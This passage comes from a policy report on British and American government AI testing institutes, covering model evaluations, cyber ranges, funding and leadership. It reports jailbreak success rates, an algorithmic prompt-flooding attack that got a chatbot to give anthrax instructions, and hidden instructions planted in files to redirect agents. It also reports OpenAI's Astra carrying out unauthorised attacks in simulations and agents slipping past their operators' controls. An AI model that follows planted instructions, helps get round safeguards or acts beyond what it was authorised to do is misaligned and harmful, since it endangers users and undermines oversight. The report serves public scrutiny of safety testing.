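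Sonnet's safeguards did badly. UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had developed against the older Sonnet, without changing it. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public test set on the first attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. The jailbreak lowered its accuracy on hard science questions only from 60.6% to 60.1%, so an attacker would have lost little of the model's ability. On harmful tasks for agents, a simple attack raised the score for successful harm from 5.8% to 70.6%. The upgraded model resisted one known attack better, complying with 19% of requests in twenty attempts, compared with 53% for the older model. US AISI found that variants of public jailbreaks got Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested.

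UK AISI concluded that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, but noted that other public systems had the same weakness. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, is more critical, describing the safeguard and biology results as "significant shortcomings". That is fair for the safeguards, but a jailbreak only gives an attacker access to what the model can already do, and the same tests found that Sonnet could not do much serious hacking.

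The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release, or as a reliable ranking of the models. They had tested a pre-release version briefly and in a few areas. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a user with more money and patience would probably get better results from the model.

### The joint test of o1

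The second joint test, of a version of o1, covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development but, unlike the first, not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It therefore didn't measure how easily an outsider could get at the model's abilities, which is half of the question of misuse, even though those abilities had grown.

The two institutes did this work before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on the day of the release, mentioned the government tests in one sentence and added that they were "not included in this report". Customers had to wait another thirteen days to read the governments' findings, compared with four weeks for Sonnet.

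### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

By 2026, the capture-the-flag tasks that Sonnet had failed were too easy for the best models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's model had a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each of these tasks tests one skill in isolation. In a real attack, an intruder has to complete dozens of connected steps across many machines, and failing at one may end the attempt.

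UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

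The ranges were easier than most real targets. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

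The next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came within weeks. UK AISI called it one of the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete a range from start to finish. A summary by ypyl (2026), *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*, reports that the model succeeded 71.4% of the time on the expert-level tasks in a set of 95 tasks of varying difficulty. In a little over ten minutes, it finished a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) that had taken human experts hours. It did not solve the industrial range.

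The same summary ranks GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview on these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 73% that UK AISI had reported for Mythos Preview in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts the two at a similar level, which is the safer reading. That a second company had reached this level matters more than the ranking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. It also thought that hacking skill was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer cannot avoid the danger simply by not training its models to hack.

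In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results from a newer copy of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. (The post gives GPT-5.5 three successes in ten on The Last Ones, where ypyl has two.) With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from the earlier copy's three successes on The Last Ones to six. The first success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement. Either way, a government that tests one copy of a model before release may overestimate how much it knows about later copies with the same name.

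UK AISI also estimated how fast these abilities were growing. It assigned each of its self-contained tasks the time a human expert would need, then found the longest tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, these were 16-minute tasks. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

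Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the faster trend, but the test had too few hard tasks to measure by how much. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. They did so even though UK AISI had limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly to keep the scores low enough to compare.

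### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy

UK AISI responded with a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The simulated company follows many of the practices security experts recommend. The builders did not deliberately leave a weak path for the model to find, as they had in earlier ranges, so a model had to discover a way in that they had not planned.

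On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are much firmer evidence than three in ten. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

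The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it was faster. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At these prices, an attacker who had the model without its safeguards could afford to try many networks and accept a high failure rate.

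Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Both models succeeded every time, so Zero Energy can distinguish them only by speed and cost.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would still face, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error also gave the model more initial access than UK AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error cannot fully explain the result, since that model never got through. But the error does weaken the claim that the Astra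 models would have beaten the network as designed, and only a repeat with the error fixed would show how much.

UK AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability and is good evidence of it, although a simulated network without defenders is an easier target than the definition suggests.

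### Whether the results changed any release

There is no public evidence that a government test result delayed, restricted or stopped the release of any of these models. For some of them, the timing alone made that unlikely.

The upgraded Sonnet is the clearest case, because the institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Anthropic still released the model with safeguards that a jailbreak designed for its predecessor could defeat. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* cites the joint test as part of Anthropic's work with outside experts and mentions no resulting change. The release was defensible because the model's dangerous abilities were modest and its rivals were no harder to jailbreak. But the test served as a credential for the release without visibly affecting it. OpenAI used its single sentence about the o1 tests in much the same way.

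Mythos Preview is the only model in this group that its developer held back from general release. UK AISI describes its first test of the model as pre-deployment, and the results fit Anthropic's decision well, but UK AISI did not claim any part in that decision. Anthropic had its own hacking tests and might well have decided the same without UK AISI's. UK AISI had published its findings on GPT-5.5 by 1 May 2026. It is unclear whether the testing began before OpenAI released the model, and nothing suggests that the findings changed the release.

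OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its own tests. The Zero Energy runs probably came too late to affect that decision. UK AISI built the range after its April report on Mythos Preview and needed five months, so it was probably not ready until mid-September at the earliest, after Astra's release on 3 September. UK AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model around 18 November with a "Critical" rating. The tests confirmed a danger that OpenAI had acknowledged and decided it could manage.

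OpenAI's case for releasing such models depends on the safeguards. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests and monitors more of the accounts' activity. A test with the safeguards switched off cannot show whether these measures work. Even a perfect score on Zero Energy therefore gave OpenAI little reason to change its release decision, unless it showed that the model was more capable than the company had assumed. Tests of the safeguards would be more directly relevant to that decision, but of the reports described here, only the Sonnet report gives detailed public results from such tests.

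The tests may have had an influence despite the lack of public evidence. A company that fixes a weakness after a private warning has little reason to advertise it, and UK AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on improving their safeguards since at least 2025. Such fixes could matter more than a delay of a few days. To show an effect, a company would have to publish what it had planned before the government test and what it changed afterwards. Neither joint report from 2024 includes that information.

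The tests more visibly affected the advice given to possible victims. After the Mythos Preview test, UK AISI urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess immediately how well they could withstand an attack. Both warnings came after the models were announced, so defenders got no head start on anyone who already had access.

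## How Britain built its AI Security Institute

In June 2023, Britain's science and technology department employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised its minister. The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined the government that month to build a team that could test frontier models. By May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and by mid-2026 the institute had more than 100.

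### Three years of growth

The institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, with initial funding of £100 million according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. In November 2023 Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit.

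The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. The Star reports that the government has backed it with £360 million in total, and that its US counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. At the exchange rate in that report, £66 million is about $88 million, so Britain spends nearly nine times as much as the US. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million, which would fund the institute for about 22 months at the current rate.

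The institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott, then its director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the total had passed 30 by the end of 2025. The count therefore rose about as fast in the second year as in the first, although the institute was growing. This is probably in part because individual tests became more elaborate. The Zero Energy cyber range alone took five months to build.

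Besides automated benchmarks and red-teaming, Ilott and Leung describe the human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial. Researchers give people such as novices or computer science students an AI model and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. Only this method directly measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, but it requires volunteers, supervision and time.

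### Researchers and their pay

The institute cannot match the pay at AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many gave up pay packages worth millions for what some called a government "tour of duty". A hundred researchers at that maximum would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22% of the £66 million budget, before pensions and employer's taxes. The institute could therefore probably afford to pay more, and salaries seem to be limited more by what a government is willing to pay its employees than by the budget.

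The institute still recruited well. Its early research directors included Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where it could work more closely with the Americans and recruit people who did not want to move to London. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts the recruitment of top technical talent among the institute's main successes.

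Hiring from the industry creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A stake held throughout would have grown up to 225-fold, before dilution by new investors. Few people will give up that much money for a public job, so a government that requires officials to sell their stakes further narrows its choice of candidates.

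A small institute also depends heavily on a few people. Ilott was its director in November 2024, and Adam Beaumont held the post a year later. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors in November 2026. Leung, who had helped build the institute's research programme, stepped back from her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

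### Computers, secure work and software

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including the national AI Research Resource. The UK government announced one of the Resource's machines, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, two months before it founded the institute. Universities and other parts of government use the same machines, so the £1.5 billion is not the institute's own budget. The institute also still needs developers' cooperation to test closed models. Companies do not give away the weights of these models, so a government tester normally reaches them through the developer's own systems, and the developer can end that access.

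Some of the work also has to stay secret. When a New York Times reporter visited the institute's offices on Parliament Square, four experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. A successful test like this produces dangerous text, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Ilott and Leung say the institute cannot publish all its results because some of the material is sensitive.

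In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, free for anyone to use. That November it added dozens of ready-made tests, and by then other governments and some leading developers were using the software. It has since released related tools, including InspectCyber for hacking tests and ControlArena for research on controlling models that might misbehave. Shared software lets other testers repeat an experiment without rebuilding it, and a country with five researchers can start from work that took Britain thousands of hours. The institute keeps some of its tools private, which is sensible because developers could train their models on any test they have seen.

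### Intelligence agencies and companies

The institute had close ties to Britain's security agencies from early on. By May 2024 its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, which intercepts communications and protects government systems, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These ties help the institute learn about real attackers, but they also mean that much of its research goes only to certain agencies and companies, so the taxpayers who fund that research cannot judge it.

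The government could buy or build the institute's other resources, but it had to rely on developers for access to unreleased models. The companies at Bletchley Park had agreed only in general terms to collaborate on testing, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute by November 2024. In late 2025 the institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. The government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere also include commitments to work with the institute.

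Companies get expert help in return. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team reports. In 2025 the institute tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Without the institute, a company would have to hire people with this knowledge, some of whom work only for governments.

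It is less clear how deep the access goes. The institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be accurate if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training data or procedures. Even then, the institute mostly studies finished or nearly finished models from the outside.

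### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, linked the change to economic growth, arguing in a statement to Parliament that Britain could create wealth with AI only if it reduced the risks, and that this included protecting national security (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He called the changes "the logical next step" (ADS Group, *UK AI Security Institute established*). The institute would work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider national security community. It would also get a new team on criminal misuse, whose tasks would include preventing abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).

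A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias in AI applications from the institute's scope, and saw a continuing need to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI. It argued that these uses bring security risks of their own because the models are vulnerable to attack.

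The institute's founding document of 2023 already covered "both AI safety and security", so the institute did not need a new name to work on hacking or weapons. It still studies models that might escape human control, and its current research areas include alignment, autonomy and the influence of AI on people's views. In 2025 it published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Its work is therefore broader than critics expected when they feared that "security" would mean only criminals and hostile states, but they were right about bias. The institute now leaves bias testing to others, even though a model that treats job applicants unfairly can harm many people without threatening national security.

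### What two years of testing found

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. It covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

The main trend is that AI models are rapidly becoming more capable. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% two years earlier. They scored higher than PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and helped novices succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. The laboratory finding matters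 more for biological risk than the test scores, because laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

Safeguards improved too. Between one generation of models and the next, the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. That would discourage a casual user, but a determined expert could still find one in a working day. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. In the spring of 2026, Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

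The government presented these findings as results from controlled tests, not as forecasts or an assessment of current real-world danger. By February the institute had already raised the report's estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing. According to the press release, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests, but within a year OpenAI's Astra was carrying out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations.

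The AI Security Institute later found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so better safeguards on closed models may delay an attacker by only about half a year.

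### Sharing the work between countries

By November 2024 ten such institutes, including Britain's, belonged to an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most members have far fewer staff than Britain's institute. The British institute hoped the network would divide the work efficiently and spare companies from dealing with each country separately.

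Its members shared the work in a joint exercise on testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, but none from the United States. The purpose was to learn how to test agents, so the scores were secondary.

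For Singapore's part, the members collected 158 tasks, 79 for each risk, mostly from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group contained traps that involved no attacker, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

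The organisers let the agents call only simulated tools, accepting less realism so that no real money or data could leave the test. They wrote these tools by hand. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to invent each tool's reply, which would have given different replies in different languages and made the comparison unfair.

An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused outright, and it failed a harmless task if it refused. On tasks with a built-in trap, it also failed if it could not use the tools. A low pass rate can therefore reflect recklessness, excessive caution or incompetence, and only the detailed records show which.

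Two language models marked each run as a pass or a fail, and people then checked their marks. The discrepancy rate was the share of tasks on which a model and the human marker disagreed, counting only tasks the human could mark. This rate misses some mistakes. A model that mistook a completed fraud for a partial one would still count as agreeing with the human, because both outcomes count as fails.

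The smaller institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and fluent speakers checked the answers. These checks mattered because the developer of one of the two tested models supported only three of the nine languages, and the developer of one of the marking models supported only English. Without fluent human markers, nobody could tell whether an agent had acted unsafely or whether the agent or the marking model had misunderstood the language. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks because the members had to decide which parts of the program code a real programmer in each country would write in the local language.

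The design drew on lessons from the network's second exercise. That exercise had used only one model for automated marking, so the organisers added another to see whether a fault was specific to one model. They also translated the instructions given to the agents and the marking models, and asked people to note invented details and contradictions between what an agent wrote and what it did. These modest improvements give a small institute a tested procedure it can reuse.

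The network cannot give its members early access to frontier models. Britain got its access through its own dealings with the companies, and it could not share an unreleased model with Kenya or Japan without the developer's consent.

### Can an institute that relies on goodwill be strict?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider the institute highly effective, point out that it has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the goodwill of the companies. A company that dislikes a harsh report can refuse to hand over its next model, so the institute has a reason to soften its reports. The government also wants other things from these companies. The October 2026 package that gave the institute £120 million also created a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

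The institute has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and on Astra's unauthorised attacks were unflattering, yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ended its access afterwards. Anthropic later gave it Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra.

Leniency would be harder to detect in what the institute leaves out. The press release on the Trends Report states that protection varies across companies but does not name the weaker ones. The institute might withhold such details for security or to avoid offending a partner, and outsiders cannot tell which. Parliament's scrutiny is therefore important, but it has not gone smoothly. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to the institute, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that it had taken almost two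 months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members were away. The institute gave evidence to the committee in October.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to the access that trust has gained the institute. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing a later model, Mythos 5, only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The comparison is loose, because that agency does not specialise in testing AI models. But companies have a reason to give more access to testers who help them fix their products than to inspectors who might fine them, and no British law required them to give any.

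Legislation can also work alongside trust. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, as a step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. They thought it would also give developers clarity. A year later, a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy.

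Events in September 2026 showed how little the institute could rely on developers' goodwill. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model to a set of American organisations without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic". A government that wants access to the next model would be expected to show such restraint. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

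But Anthropic does not seem to have acted because it resented strict British testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked American companies to wait for US tests before sharing new models with the institute. In June the US government had already refused Britain an exemption from its export limits on Anthropic's models. The usual objection about companies' goodwill therefore overlooks that Britain's access also depends on the American government. A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but it would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not yet offering there.

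## The US testing centre and its changes of name, remit and leadership

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Britain founded its own testing body the same month. The US institute is part of NIST, the department's standards agency. It has changed its name twice since it was founded, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026.

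### Three names and two remits

As the AI Safety Institute, the centre studied the risks of AI systems and advised people how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It drafted guidelines for developers and tested two models jointly with its British counterpart. In late 2024, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco.

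On 3 June 2025, a date that the trade publication MeriTalk gives, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was that people had imposed "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". Lutnick did not abolish the testing. The statement gives the centre six duties:

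- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- develop tests with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies
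- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

The tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The centre's approach to other countries changed more. In 2024 the US government was bringing foreign institutes together to work on safety, and a year later it wanted the centre to defend American companies against foreign rules.

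The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" for all federal departments and agencies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his explanation that "it's not artificial, it's super". By 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) was using the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department does not seem to have given a separate reason for the change.

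This time the remit stayed the same. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the new text no longer lists NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner. The centre still tests the same kinds of models, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

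The centre's work has spread beyond the examples listed in its remit. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls. This kind of loss of control was a typical concern of the old Safety Institute, and the centre has returned to it even though the administration removed "safety" from its name.

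### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the centre in August 2024. In May 2026 MeriTalk reported that the centre had reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let the centre test models before and after public release and do research with the companies. The centre expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so each company decides for itself whether to fix any problems the tests find.

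In the same month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The remaining descriptions do not specify how many days before release the centre gets a model, whether it can test the model without safeguards, or whether it needs the company's consent to publish. It is also unclear what the renegotiation changed. The public therefore cannot tell whether a company is keeping its agreement, which was also the problem with the promises made at Bletchley Park.

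When it announced the new agreements, the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of advanced models that were still unreleased. If the count starts with the first agreements, that is about two a month. The figure is not comparable with UK AISI's count of models tested, because a tester can evaluate one model several times. The centre's total may also include short checks, repeat tests after release and tests of foreign models.

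Outsiders can examine only a small part of this work. NIST's list of the centre's news shows about half a dozen model assessments, roughly half from after the announcement. Nearly all the assessments are of Chinese models. The list clearly shows only one assessment of an American model, a joint test with the British from 2024. The figure of 40 is good evidence that companies hand over their models, but it doesn't show how thorough the tests were or what they found.

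Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none attributed to the American centre. The American testers may have found less, or they may have reported their findings privately and the companies left them out.

### Money, staff and directors

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. In 2026 it also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan covers two years, so Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million. UK AISI has nearly six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

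The American centre is limited more by its size than by the quality of its work. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models, and many people think the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a memo titled *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The memo credited the centre with consistently rigorous evaluations and also relayed reports that NIST's offices were "crumbling".

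In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days after he started. By Mitchell's account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said Fall would bring the scientific leadership the centre needed.

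Critics suspect that the real reason was Burns's last employer, Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". Another reasonable objection to Burns, which the department did not raise in public, was that he would have had to judge the models of a company he had just left and those of its rivals. Britain faced a similar problem with Ian Hogarth, who kept his job after selling his shares in Anthropic.

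Fall resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. It made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre alongside his existing job. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the lack of stable leadership. Khanna (2026) first writes that Fall resigned and later cites reports that the White House ousted him. The department had expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but more than three months later it still had not, according to an Associated Press story of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

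### Moving closer to the White House

According to the same story, which relies on two unnamed former officials, the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier account from the news site The Information, which Reuters relayed in October. In that account, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was also said to be planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

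A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The centre's recent history supports this. It is officially the industry's main point of contact in the government, but the White House left it out of the agencies in "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for software flaws that also manages access to some advanced models. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the company withdrew them in June 2026, yet Transformer found that its results had little influence on the government's handling of the affair. Some supporters of the move also hope it will bring the centre more money.

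Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (AP) that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Both sides may be right, because an institute can have influence with or without independence. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer, and few people thought this had cost the institute its independence. But UK AISI kept publishing unwelcome results about the leading companies' models, whereas the US administration, Transformer reports, stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026, months before the planned move. Being in the Commerce Department had therefore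 not protected the centre's independence, and reporting more directly to the White House would add little to the government's power to stop it from publishing.

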